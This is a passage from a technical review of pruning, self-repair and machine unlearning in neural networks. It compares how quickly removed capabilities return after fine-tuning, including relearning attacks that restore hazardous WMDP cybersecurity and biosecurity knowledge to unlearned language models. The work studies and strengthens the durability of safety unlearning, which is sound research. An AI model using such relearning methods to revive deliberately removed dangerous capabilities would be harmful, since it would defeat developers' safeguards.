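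Other heads had taken over the job, and Wang and colleagues examined the eight most influential. Before the knockout, four of these had behaved much like name movers. The other four had behaved differently. For example, two of them had copied both names equally.

Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout in training had caused this. GPT-2 was trained with a dropout rate of 0.1, according to *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025). But ordinary dropout removes individual values inside the network, so it would almost never have silenced a whole head during training.

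Dropout cannot be the only reason networks compensate for a removed component, because the 7-billion-parameter model in *The Hydra Effect* was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues gave the model 1,209 prompts that require a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then compared how much the layer had directly added to the predicted word's score with how far that score fell. At the middle layers, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the lost contribution.

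Part of this compensation came from other attention layers. In one example, removing layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more. The rest came from late feed-forward blocks, which normally push down the score of the leading word but did so less when the attention layer was removed. When the researchers removed layer 23 of 32, almost all the compensation came from these feed-forward blocks.

Removing one component can make another suppress a word's score less, which can look like a backup copy taking over. Suppose an early component adds 1 to the score and a later component reacts by subtracting 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. If removing the early component also stops the subtraction, the score falls by only 0.3 instead of 1. The network then seems to have repaired 70% of the damage, although no remaining component has learned to do what the missing one did.

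In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads and tested the models on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens per model. If, for example, a head directly added 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but removing it lowered the score by only 0.2, they counted the remaining 0.3 as self-repair. Many heads in the later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

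They traced up to about 30% of the effect to normalization, a step that divides the network's internal signal by its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the signal smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger, including the other components' support for the right word, even if the network has no spare copy of the head. But they argue that some backup heads can do the removed head's job. The backup name movers in GPT-2 move names in other kinds of text, and also when given the input that the regular name movers normally get.

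Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in both GPT-2 and LLaMA. Liu and colleagues note that LLaMA's developers do not report using dropout, so self-repair in a model does not indicate that it was trained with dropout. None of these experiments compares two models that differ only in dropout, so they leave open whether dropout strengthens self-repair.

Dropout may instead affect which kind of compensation a model has. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer has just added, but not in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. They suggest dropout may be the reason, since Phi-3, like GPT-2, has dropout steps after its attention and feed-forward blocks. This is plausible because, under dropout, the output a layer would learn to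 cancel may be missing. If they are right, self-repair should come more from reduced suppression in models trained without dropout, and more from real backups in models trained with it. But two families are a small sample, and they differ from the other five in more than dropout.

### What a harmless cut leaves behind

When other components hold copies of a capability, pruning can shrink the model without removing the capability. For example, deleting all three of GPT-2's name mover heads to stop it from completing sentences with the correct name would leave a slightly smaller model that still completes them.

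The reverse inference, from a harmless cut to surviving copies, is weaker. A cut can also be harmless because training had already made the deleted units unimportant, as in targeted dropout, because a later component stops subtracting from the output, or because normalization amplifies what is left. In all these cases the model still has the capability, but a second, deeper cut would have different effects. It would have to remove any surviving copies, whereas removing a single component would be enough if the capability now depends on that component alone.

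All of this assumes that the test measures the capability in question. Most of the experiments above measured overall perplexity or accuracy, which can hide the complete loss of a small capability. Suppose a model needs a particular fact to predict one word in every 100,000, and pruning raises the loss on that word from 0.1 to 10. The average loss then rises by about 0.0001, which raises a perplexity of 20.780 to 20.782. Fan and colleagues' eight-layer model could have lost thousands of rare facts with little effect on its score, or it could have kept nearly all of them.

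Fan and colleagues chose which layers to cut by position, Gomez and colleagues chose units by the size of their weights, and Morcos and colleagues and Pan and colleagues chose them at random. None of them were trying to remove a particular capability. A developer who wants to do that would look for the components that matter most to it, and a network that withstands random cuts will not necessarily withstand targeted ones.

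The self-repair experiments do test specific functions, and they suggest that disabling the most active components may not be enough to remove one. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports a test on induction heads, which help a model continue a passage it has already seen. In each model, the researchers disabled the five heads with the strongest induction behaviour. This removed only 4.7% of the benefit of repetition in GPT-2 medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 large. In four other models, the five heads mattered on their own, but their effect overlapped heavily with that of the larger group of heads around them. Rushing and Nanda, however, had the impression that induction heads are not self-repaired. Both could be right if the other heads were already doing the same work before the cut, which would be redundancy rather than self-repair.

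### The missing relearning experiment

No published study seems to have varied the rate of random structured dropout, removed a chosen function, and measured how quickly fine-tuning brings it back. Such a study would train otherwise identical networks at several dropout rates, including zero, with and without the forget set. It would then prune the same number of components from each network and compare their relearning curves. This would take little compute with small image networks like the ones Morcos and colleagues used.

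The closest experiment edited facts instead of pruning components. Liu and colleagues pretrained versions of BERT, an older language model, with and without ordinary dropout. They then tried to change facts the models had learned by reassigning answers within a category, such as giving one country another's capital. One editing method, MEND, which converts a training gradient into a weight change, succeeded more often in the models trained without dropout. The other, ReFT, which alters the model's internal representations, worked equally well in both.

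Liu and colleagues explain the MEND result by proposing that dropout leaves several independent copies of each fact, which makes the fact harder to change. The theory of random dropout would suggest this, but they did not look for the copies, and the ReFT result does not support the idea. The models trained with dropout were also worse at predicting text, so they may have been harder to edit for some other reason. Liu and colleagues also did not fine-tune the edited models to see how fast the original facts came back, which is the most important test for this question.

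## Pruning a function and then retraining the network

Nobody seems to have pruned a function from a network trained with structured dropout and then retrained the network, but several groups have cut parts out of ordinary networks and retrained them. Nothing forced those networks to spread a function over many components, so any recovery in them gives a baseline. A dropout-trained network would have to relearn faster than that for the difference to be attributed to dropout.

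### Random cuts in image networks

Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018), in *Recovering from Random Pruning*, deleted filters from VGG-16, an image classifier with about 69% accuracy on ImageNet. Starting from the last convolutional layer and working backwards, they deleted the same share of filters from each layer and fine-tuned for one epoch (one pass through the data) before moving to the next. Then they fine-tuned the whole network. With a random half of the filters deleted, accuracy recovered to 56.9% when this final fine-tuning used a tenth of the training images, and to 67.0% when it used all of them. Accuracy was between about 66% and 68% with six methods of picking the least important filters, so these methods had almost no advantage over random deletion.

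They attribute the recovery to plasticity, the surviving filters' ability to learn new work. The survivors might also have already been able to do much of the old work. *Studying the Plasticity in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks using Random Pruning* (2018), a longer version of the study, includes a comparison that helps separate these explanations. A VGG-16 built with half the filters and trained from scratch reached only 61.9%, about five points less than the pruned network of the same shape. The surviving weights apparently helped, although the pruned network had also had more training in total.

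The longer study also retrained only some of the layers. Retraining just the fully connected layers at the end of the network brought accuracy to 8%, while retraining just the convolutional layers brought it to 66.2%. In the earlier toy model with a feature and a read-out, recovery was quick because the feature was intact and only the read-out had to be relearned. Here pruning had damaged the features, so retraining the read-out alone helped little.

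Dropout can't be the main reason for this recovery. The standard recipe for VGG-16 applies dropout only to the fully connected layers, which Mittal and colleagues did not prune, and ResNet-50 normally uses none. Yet ResNet-50, which originally scored 74.5%, recovered to 68.3% after losing a random half of the filters in 16 of its layers and being fine-tuned on only a tenth of the data. Both scores, however, cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the fine-tuning data included every class, so they are weak evidence about whether one chosen function would return.

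### Cutting place names out of a language model

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) fine-tuned three small language models (DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2) to find names in news text and label each one as a person, place, organisation or something else. They then chose one function, the concept of place names, and tried to remove it.

To find the neurons involved, they averaged each neuron's activation over words that named places and over words that didn't, then ranked the neurons from the largest gap between the two averages to the smallest. They set the weights of the top half of all the neurons to zero, a very large cut for one concept, and retrained the model on the same labelled news sentences as before.

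The F1 scores below combine the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of real names it finds, and a perfect score is 1. They cover all four kinds of name and are averages over three runs.

| Model and neurons removed | Before the cut | After the cut | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
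| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost nearly all its performance when pruned and regained most of it after two epochs of retraining. Lo and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to remove a concept permanently.

The result is real, but it shows only that the capability returned. It doesn't show a head start. The retraining set had about 15,000 sentences with 7,140 place names in them, and the original fine-tuning on that set had lasted just three epochs. So DistilBERT took three epochs to learn the task and two to relearn most of it. The study lacks a comparator, which here would be a DistilBERT that had never been fine-tuned on names, with the same neurons missing, trained on the same sentences. (Even this comparator would have read about plenty of places in pretraining. A stricter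 one would have to be pretrained without them, which is hardly practical.)

After eight epochs, DistilGPT2 scored 0.507, well above its score before pruning. It evidently hadn't finished learning the task before it was pruned, so some of its apparent recovery is just more training.

It is also doubtful that the chosen neurons carried the concept. In DistilGPT2, removing a random half of the neurons did far more damage than removing the half ranked highest for place names. Lo and colleagues say this is to be expected because random neurons probably don't capture the concepts the task needs. That explanation seems backwards, since removing neurons that don't matter should do less harm. They report no random cut for DistilBERT, so its collapse may have come from losing the place-name neurons or simply from losing half the network. In one DistilBERT run, the score on place names alone fell to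 0.049, about as low as the score on names in general, so what the cut removed wasn't specific to places.

They also used the ranking to see where the concept went. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of the high-ranking neurons fell from 22% to 9% after pruning and retraining, while layer 4's share rose from 14% to 20%. They found a similar shift towards earlier layers in DistilGPT2, where the last layer's share fell from 26% to 8%. However, in their table for the random cut, the last layer's share in the unpruned DistilGPT2 is 7%, not 26%. Both figures should describe the same starting model, so I would put little weight on the direction of the shift in DistilGPT2.

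The neurons that came to respond to place names had often responded to something similar before. One neuron in layer 5 of DistilBERT originally responded most to a mixed set of words including "1970", "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs of retraining, its top words included "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus", and after eight they included "Bronze" again. Lo and colleagues describe such neurons as primed for relearning but warn that the exact relationship between old and new concepts is unclear.

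Priming could plausibly bring a capability back quickly, because a neuron that already responds to nationalities needs only a small change to respond to countries. But, as with the blood types earlier, a comparison network never trained on the capability might have the same primed neurons and learn it just as fast.

### Wrong labels that return without being shown again

An experiment by Maini and colleagues almost entirely avoids the need for a comparator. They trained ordinary image networks, without the image-specific neurons described earlier, on data with a tenth of the labels wrong. Then they reset one layer to its random starting weights, froze all the others, and retrained the reset layer on only the correctly labelled images.

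Suppose one of the training images is a frog labelled "truck". The reset layer is retrained without this image. Because the wrong labels were picked at random, the network can't infer this one from the correctly labelled images. A network that had never trained on the wrong labels would most likely classify the image as a frog. Yet for most layers, the network went back to labelling it "truck", and accuracy on the wrong labels returned to nearly 100%.

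The information must have been in the frozen layers. The reset layer only had to learn to pass signals between its neighbours again, and presumably learning to do this for ordinary images was enough to do it for the mislabelled ones too. This is strong evidence of residual redundancy, because the network was not retrained on the mislabelled images. A developer who erased one layer to remove a memorised fact could therefore bring the fact back by repairing the model on harmless data.

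Maini and colleagues point out that if the wrong labels return, the reset layer wasn't needed to store them, but if they don't return, that doesn't prove the layer stored them. Retraining may instead have found a different solution that fits the clean images but no longer uses what the other layers hold.

While they retrained layer 5 of their network for handwritten digits, accuracy on the wrong labels climbed above 70%, then fell below 10% by the end. The peak shows that the other layers still held most of the information, but the final score alone would suggest that the labels had been stored in layer 5. A relearning test should therefore report the whole curve, since a low score at the end doesn't prove that a capability is gone.

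They repeated the experiment with unusual but correctly labelled images instead of mislabelled ones, including images that networks tend to misclassify unless trained on them. Every layer was redundant for these. Generalisation may have helped, since the labels were correct, but it is unlikely to explain accuracy close to 100% on images chosen because networks generalise to them badly.

The same kind of network looks much more fragile at the level of single neurons. Maini and colleagues searched for the neurons that mattered most to one image and switched them off one at a time. The predicted class changed after about five neurons on average for a mislabelled image, and after about 16 for a correctly labelled one. This is consistent with the layer result, because a prediction can change while much of the memory remains. They didn't retrain the networks after these smaller cuts, so they couldn't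 see how much of the memory was left.

### Unlearning by pruning

Researchers have since turned pruning into an unlearning method. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, measured each neuron's average activation on a forget set and on a retain set, and removed the neurons with the highest ratio of forget-set to retain-set activation. They removed 2% of the feed-forward neurons at a time and recalculated the ratios after each round, because backup neurons can take over when others are removed. With computer code as the forget set, this reduced the largest OPT model's accuracy by about 35% on code and by 5% on general text. They did not fine-tune the pruned models to test whether the ability to write code returned.

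Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *Distance Is Not Enough*, which provides the best evidence so far on pruning and relearning in language models. They used a Llama model with about a billion weights and TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors, with a tenth of the data as the forget set. For comparison, they used the same model trained only on the other nine tenths.

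Their own method, Forget-Retain Pruning, scores individual weights rather than neurons. A weight scores highly if it is large and its input is much more active on the forget set than on the retain set. They set the top-scoring 3% of weights in the feed-forward blocks to zero, then fine-tuned the model on both sets together.

The model's knowledge was measured by how much of an answer it had to be given before it could complete the rest word for word. If it needs the first 15 tokens of a 20-token answer, it scores about 0.25, because it produced the last quarter itself.

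| Epochs of fine-tuning | Pruned model | Never-trained comparator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.062 | 0.060 |
| 1 | 0.120 | 0.068 |
| 2 | 0.161 | 0.084 |
| 3 | 0.203 | 0.097 |
| 5 | 0.318 | 0.126 |
| 10 | 0.752 | 0.365 |

Before fine-tuning, the two models scored almost the same on this test. After one epoch, the pruned model had improved about as much as the comparator did in five. This is a fast return as defined here, and the score immediately after pruning did not predict it.

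The pruned model's general abilities were also damaged. It scored 0.405 on a set of general measures, against 0.593 for the comparator, and fine-tuning closed some of that gap. The answers probably did not return simply because the model got better at answering questions of any kind, since the comparator had its general abilities intact throughout and still scored only 0.060 at the start.

Fine-tuning on the retain set alone gives a cleaner result, because that set contains none of the forgotten answers. The pruned model's score still rose from 0.062 to 0.100, while the comparator's stayed at 0.059. The effect is much smaller than in Maini and colleagues' image networks, but it is also evidence that something specific to the forget set survived pruning.

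Chen and colleagues explain why this kind of fine-tuning recovers less. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the activity of its input. If that input is active only on forgotten content, retain data gives the weight almost no gradient, so it stays at zero. Forget data activates the input again, which lets the weight regrow. A wholly pruned neuron usually can't recover this way, but when a cut removes a single weight, the neurons at both ends still work. Some of the recovery in the table may therefore come from cut weights regrowing rather than from copies elsewhere.

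They also tested Pochinkov and Schoots' method, which removes whole neurons and is closer to the pruning discussed in the rest of this reference. It removed less to begin with. The model scored 0.131 after pruning and 0.275 after one epoch on both sets. In a Llama model three times as large, the score rose from 0.217 to 0.507, while the comparator's rose from 0.063 to 0.075. It is impossible to tell from these scores whether the surviving neurons held copies of the answers or the ranking had missed neurons that should have been pruned.

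Pruning more weights leaves less of the capability behind but damages the model more. When Chen and colleagues removed 10% of the feed-forward weights instead of 3%, the billion-weight model scored 0.064 after fine-tuning on the retain set, close to the comparator. But the larger cut reduced relearning by badly damaging the model, whose general score immediately after pruning was 0.143, against the comparator's 0.593.

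Pruning was still more durable than the alternatives tested. RMU, which retrains a model's internal representations instead of cutting weights, lowered the score to 0.035, further than pruning did, but one epoch of training on both sets brought it back to 0.461.

Forget-Retain Pruning removed only part of the hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 58.3% to 42.9%, still well above the 25% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning on retain data left accuracy at 41.7%, but that data contained nothing about cyberattacks. In a different model with 7 billion weights, the same procedure reduced accuracy from 44.6% to 34.4%, and fine-tuning raised it to 37.6%.

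Image generators can recover pruned capabilities without any training. In *Roots Beneath the Cut*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) used only the surviving weights to restore objects that pruning had erased from Stable Diffusion. A classifier recognised the erased object in 92.7% of generated images before pruning, 8% after pruning and 54% after restoration.

### Did dropout make these functions harder to remove?

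All three of Lo and colleagues' models come from a family of designs that uses ordinary dropout. DistilBERT and DistilGPT2 have a default rate of 0.1, the same as GPT-2. Llama's developers report no dropout, yet capabilities still returned quickly in Chen and colleagues' Llama models, so dropout isn't necessary for a fast return. Comparing the two studies can't show whether dropout makes the return faster, because they differ in almost everything else.

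Pochinkov and Schoots compared OPT, Galactica and RoBERTa, which were trained with a dropout rate of 0.1, with Pythia, which was trained without dropout. They expected dropout to create redundancy and so make it harder to remove one skill without harming others. They found the opposite when they pruned feed-forward neurons. The largest difference they achieved between the drop in accuracy on code and the drop in accuracy on general text was 59.6 points for OPT, 58.3 for RoBERTa and 52.4 for Galactica, compared with 46.2 for Pythia.

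This is weak evidence against the redundancy theory. The models also differ in their training data and, in some cases, their activation functions and training tasks. When Pochinkov and Schoots pruned neurons in the attention layers instead, Pythia had the largest gap of the four, at 46.6 points, and OPT the smallest, at 28.4.

A skill can also be both redundant and separable. Suppose dropout leads a model to store a coding skill in ten neurons instead of three, and none of the ten does anything else. If the ranking identifies all ten, pruning them can still remove the skill without harming performance on general text. If it identifies only eight, the model may fail every coding test but relearn the skill quickly from the remaining two. Fine-tuning the pruned OPT and Pythia models on a little code, alongside versions with no earlier training on code, would have shown whether pruning had removed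 the whole skill or left part of it.

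## Relearning attacks on models unlearned after training

Post-hoc unlearning works on any finished model, without pruning or preparation during training. It takes far less compute than training a new model and needs few labelled examples. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, suppressed whole capabilities in small language models almost completely after labelling less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. Removable components have to be built in from the start of training, so they are worth the trouble only if the capabilities deleted with them take longer to return than those removed by post-hoc unlearning.

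### What post-hoc methods change

The simplest method, gradient ascent, moves the weights in whatever direction raises the loss on the forget set. The loss has no upper limit, so this can go on until the model is useless. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a gentler replacement, NPO. It adapts a technique for training models on pairs of good and bad answers, treating each text in the forget set as a bad answer with no good one to match. If r is the text's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning, and β is a setting, then

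loss = (2/β) · log(1 + rᵝ)

The gradient that makes the text less likely is 2rᵝ/(1 + rᵝ) times as strong as in gradient ascent, where r is the text's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning. This factor starts at 1. With β = 1, it falls to 0.18 when the text is ten times less likely than before, and to 0.02 when it is a hundred times less likely. This protects the rest of the model, but it also means that training almost stops once the text is unlikely, even if the weights still encode much of it.

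*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) and WMDP, a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry that serve as a proxy for knowledge useful to attackers. RMU pushes the activations at one layer towards a random direction on forget-set text and keeps them close to their original values on ordinary text. In the original experiments, RMU changed only that layer and the two before it, so every other layer kept what it had learned.

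MaxEnt (maximising entropy) trains the model to give every possible next token the same probability on forget-set text, while training normally on the retain set.

These losses measure only the model's outputs or its activations at one layer, not what the weights contain, so any change that produces the right outputs or activations satisfies them. Blocking the last step of a computation may be enough, and that is a much smaller change than erasing all the earlier steps. The methods are still standard. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) used NPO and RMU as its baselines.

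### Testing on facts the attacker did not retrain

In early relearning tests, researchers fine-tuned a model on some of the forgotten material and counted the steps until it recovered. Deeb and Roger argued in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) that such tests lacked a reliable baseline and risked teaching the model the answers.

They therefore split each forget set into five parts of 157 questions. After unlearning all five, they fine-tuned the model on four parts and tested it on the fifth. They used a generous fine-tuning budget of six epochs at each of six learning rates and kept the best score. They unlearned with plain sentences but fine-tuned and tested with multiple-choice questions, so that a method could not pass by suppressing only one format.

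The facts had to be independent of each other. For example, learning that Juan Carlos became king of Spain in 1975 doesn't help a model work out that Pac-Man came out in 1980. A model that had never learned the fifth part should stay near 25%, the score for guessing among four answers, however long it trains on the other four parts. If a model does much better, the answers must have been in its weights already.

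This solves most of the comparator problem, because the never-trained model's score is known in advance. Deeb and Roger checked this score using invented people with random birth years. After fine-tuning on four parts of the data, a model that had never seen these people before scored at most 31.2% on the fifth part, with a margin of error of up to 5.5 points.

They tested RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set, and training on wrong answers, mostly on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. They set each method's strength so that retain-set accuracy fell by no more than 5%. The forget sets covered facts from pretraining: dates of historical events, general exam questions and WMDP questions. After the attack, accuracy on the held-out questions was at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning.

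The 88% recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. If the original model scores 65%, a model that only guesses has a recovery rate of 38%. A recovery rate of 88% then means a score of about 57%, which is 80% of the way from guessing back to the original, so most of the knowledge did return. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce retain-set accuracy to 25%, the model recovered the historical dates.

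Hinton and Plaut found the same pattern in their small network, where retraining some pairs restored the others. Deeb and Roger suggest a slightly different explanation, that unlearning makes the model less likely to produce any of the forgotten facts and fine-tuning on some of them reverses this for all of them.

To check that their test could detect hidden facts, they built a model that had to contain the facts. They taught it the invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. Then they froze those layers and changed only the second half to make the model forget some birthdays and keep others. Accuracy fell to 35% on the forgotten birthdays and was 82% on the rest. The attack then quickly raised accuracy on the forgotten ones to 83%.

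The invented birthdays did not always come back, though. When unlearning could change every layer, the recovery rate was still high for RMU but under 35% for the other two methods, which is little better than guessing if the original model knew nearly all the birthdays. The model had learned these facts in a short round of fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger suspect that such changes are shallow and easy to reverse. Benchmarks that teach a model invented facts just before unlearning may therefore make removal look more durable than it is for facts from pretraining. One such benchmark is TOFU, which Chen and colleagues used in their pruning experiments.

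The design is also hard to apply widely. Deeb and Roger had to cut WMDP from 3,260 questions to 785 to get independent ones. The design does not work for skills such as programming, where practice on some problems helps with others, so a test of a skill still needs a comparison model that was never trained on that skill.

### Why the changes are easy to undo

The 88% figure is for methods from 2024. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the same test to explain why those methods failed and to build methods whose unlearning lasts longer.

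They looked at the directions in which a model's activations vary. At any layer, the activations for a token form a long list of numbers. Across the forget set, these lists differ a great deal along a few directions, the dominant components, and only slightly along the many others, the minor components. Xiao and colleagues argue that the dominant directions carry structure that many texts share, while the minor ones carry what is specific to individual texts. (These "components" are directions in the activations, not parts of the network that someone could remove.)

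In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, unlearning mostly moved the activations along the dominant directions. A relearning attack then reversed the changes in those directions, often by more than 90%, but reversed much less along the minor ones. Their theory gives the share of a change that an attack reverses as approximately

1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variance along the direction, T is the number of fine-tuning steps, and c is a constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time an attack has reversed 90% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 2% along the second. The formula relies on a linear approximation of training, and it assumes that the attacker's data varies along the same dominant directions as the forget set.

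Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) subtracts the average activation and the top few dominant directions before computing the unlearning loss, which steers the changes into the minor directions. The researchers added MCU to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of feed-forward blocks away from their original directions. They also combined MCU with Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the gradient. The table gives accuracy on held-out facts before and after the attack.

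| Method | WMDP cybersecurity, before | After | Historical dates, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 33.0% | 64.3% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 30.8% | 54.9% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 27.0% | 51.5% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 29.0% | 49.5% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 32.7% | 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 25.9% | 30.9% |

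The original model scored 57.6% on the cybersecurity questions and 68.4% on the dates, so RMU alone lost almost all its effect after the attack. Adding MCU without CIR changed little, except for RMU on the dates. Most of the improvement came from CIR, and MCU added to it. Xiao and colleagues emphasise the gap between the scores before and after the attack. Adding MCU to MLP Breaking with CIR narrowed this gap from 17.0 to 5.7 points on cybersecurity, but about half of the narrowing came from a higher score before the attack.

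CIR's success still supports their explanation, since CIR also avoids the dominant directions. A control experiment supports it too. When they subtracted the same number of random directions instead of the dominant ones, accuracy after the attack was 37.6%, about the same as with CIR alone.

The durable models also kept most of their general ability. With the last method in the table, the model unlearned on cybersecurity scored 64.7% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, compared with 65.1% originally and 52.8% after RMU. Xu and colleagues' durable removal and Chen and colleagues' larger cut had both badly damaged the model. However, slow recovery doesn't show that the capability was erased. Xiao and colleagues' own formula implies that a longer attack reverses more of the change, although they also argue that gradients along the minor directions largely cancel out across examples.

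### Forgotten classes and faces

Image classifiers show more directly where the leftover knowledge is. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) tried to restore a class that networks had unlearned, without using any images. They froze every layer except the last, which uses the network's features to choose a class.

To retrain the final layer, they ran random feature vectors through it. Vectors that it confidently assigned to one of the remaining classes kept that label. They gave the forgotten class's label to the vectors it classified with the least confidence, which lie near the boundaries between classes. If the features still set the forgotten class apart, a small update to the final layer may be enough for the model to recognise it again.

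Relearning raised accuracy on a forgotten CIFAR-10 class from 0.0% to 99.8% in a network unlearned with the Bad Teacher method, but only from 0.1% to 11.0% in one unlearned with the Negative Gradient+ method. Images of the forgotten class still formed a tight cluster in the Bad Teacher network's features but were scattered in the other network's.

Dehghani and colleagues also retrained a network without the class for comparison. Averaged over all ten classes, its accuracy on the missing class rose from zero to 32.7% after the same procedure. Features learned from nine kinds of object evidently help distinguish the tenth. Bad Teacher reached 96.2%, so it had left some information about the class in the network. SCRUB, another method, reached 33.2%, which is almost the same as the retrained network's accuracy but would look like a serious failure without that comparison.

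In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested a model that answers questions about pictures. They made it forget the faces of three celebrities, then fine-tuned it on photographs of them (the "forget data"). Fine-tuning on 1% of this data, about a dozen photographs, cut the forgetting achieved by one method, SLUG, by more than 80%. Another method, Mmunlearner, lost much of its effect only when they used at least half the data. Fine-tuning on up to 1,000 unrelated images did not restore the forgotten faces and mainly harmed the model's memory for the faces it was supposed to keep.

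The SLUG result probably reflects knowledge still stored in the model, but without a comparison model that was never trained on the faces, the test cannot rule out that the dozen photographs taught the model the faces from scratch.

### How the training text encoded the facts

In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) asked whether the way a model first learns a fact affects how well it can later unlearn it. They fine-tuned three small language models on invented biographies, varying only the wording and arrangement of the facts. They then applied either gradient ascent or a method that trains a copy of the model heavily on the forget set and subtracts the resulting weight changes.

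They scored each model on how much it kept as it forgot. A score of 0.5 means that the model lost the facts it should keep as fast as the facts it should forget, and a higher score is better. These are the results for gradient ascent on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights:

| How the training text presented the facts | Score |
| --- | --- |
| One sentence per fact | 0.62 |
| Three paraphrases of each fact to be forgotten, one sentence for the others | 0.56 |
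| Three paraphrases of every fact | 0.63 |
| Paragraphs mixing facts to forget and facts to keep | 0.50 |
| The same kind of paragraphs, with each fact in its own sentence | 0.61 |

Training the model on three paraphrases of each fact to be forgotten made the facts harder to remove cleanly. Each wording may have created a partly separate route to the fact, much like residual redundancy. But the paraphrases also tripled the model's training on those facts, so repetition could explain the result equally well.

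The mixed paragraphs had a larger effect, and unlearning individual facts from them barely worked. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model trained on such paragraphs ties everything about a person to the person's name. When they removed everything about a person at once, the score rose to 0.56. Tying components to documents will create the same difficulty if a document contains both facts to delete and facts to keep. The experiment did not include a relearning attack, so it does not show which kinds of text lead to faster recovery.

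### The same outputs from different weights

Perhaps an unlearning method that matched the never-trained model more closely would remove the head start. Lee and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which the match is almost perfect. They trained one language model on English and Korean text and another, the comparator, on only the English text, each with 100 million weights. They then distilled the comparator into the bilingual model, which means they trained the bilingual model to reproduce the comparator's output probabilities, in this case in both languages. They also distilled the comparator into a new network with random starting weights.

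Both students ended up behaving almost exactly like the comparator. But when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned all three on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual student learned it much faster than the comparator and the student that had started from random weights, which learned at about the same speed. They found the same pattern in arithmetic, where the skills to forget were multiplication and division.

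The two students learned from the same teacher, gave nearly the same outputs, and differed only in their starting weights. The faster relearning must therefore have come from what remained of those weights. This is the clearest evidence that a model can pass every test of its outputs and still relearn quickly.

Developers normally don't have a model that was never trained on the unwanted skill, so Lee and colleagues next used ordinary unlearned models as teachers. They suppressed Korean or arithmetic with MaxEnt, RMU, or gradient ascent combined with retain-set training, then distilled each unlearned model into a randomly initialized network. Distillation slowed relearning in every case, sometimes almost to the comparator's rate, but it worked less well when the teacher was poor. In arithmetic, the RMU teacher scored 62% on the skills to keep and 6.8% on the skills to forget, compared with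 80% and 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher.

Starting from random weights is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly before distilling into it. In this method, called UNDO, the new starting weights are

(1 − α) · (unlearned weights) + αβ · (random noise)

With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the network starts from scratch. A higher α made relearning slower but required more distillation to repair the model. For Korean, even α = 0.2 helped noticeably, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At its strongest, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the compute. The noise mattered little, and shrinking all the weights alone also worked.

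UNDO was less impressive on a realistic task, when Lee and colleagues used it to remove WMDP knowledge from a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters. Relearning slowed, but the model scored nearly 5% lower on MMLU, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers think they distilled on too little text, equal to 0.015% of the original pretraining data.

### Which lessons apply to pruning

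Pruning could remove only the read-out and leave the feature intact, as in the earlier two-layer example. Bad Teacher left the network in much the same state, as did Deeb and Roger's model with its frozen first half. Pruning may even leave more for fine-tuning to build on than UNDO does, because it doesn't change the surviving weights, while UNDO damages every weight.

Post-hoc unlearning usually moves the weights only a short distance, and fine-tuning can move them back. A pruned neuron normally stays at zero, so fine-tuning has to restore the capability through the surviving components. This should be easier after random dropout than after data-tied dropout.

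The 88% recovery rate is a poor predictor of recovery in pruned models. It probably depends on fine-tuning reversing a suppression that post-hoc training applies to the whole forget set at once, and pruning adds no such suppression. Xiao and colleagues' result does not transfer directly either, because deleting a component removes its contribution along both dominant and minor directions. The remaining components might regain the shared structure quickly and the specific facts slowly, but Xiao and colleagues did not test pruning.

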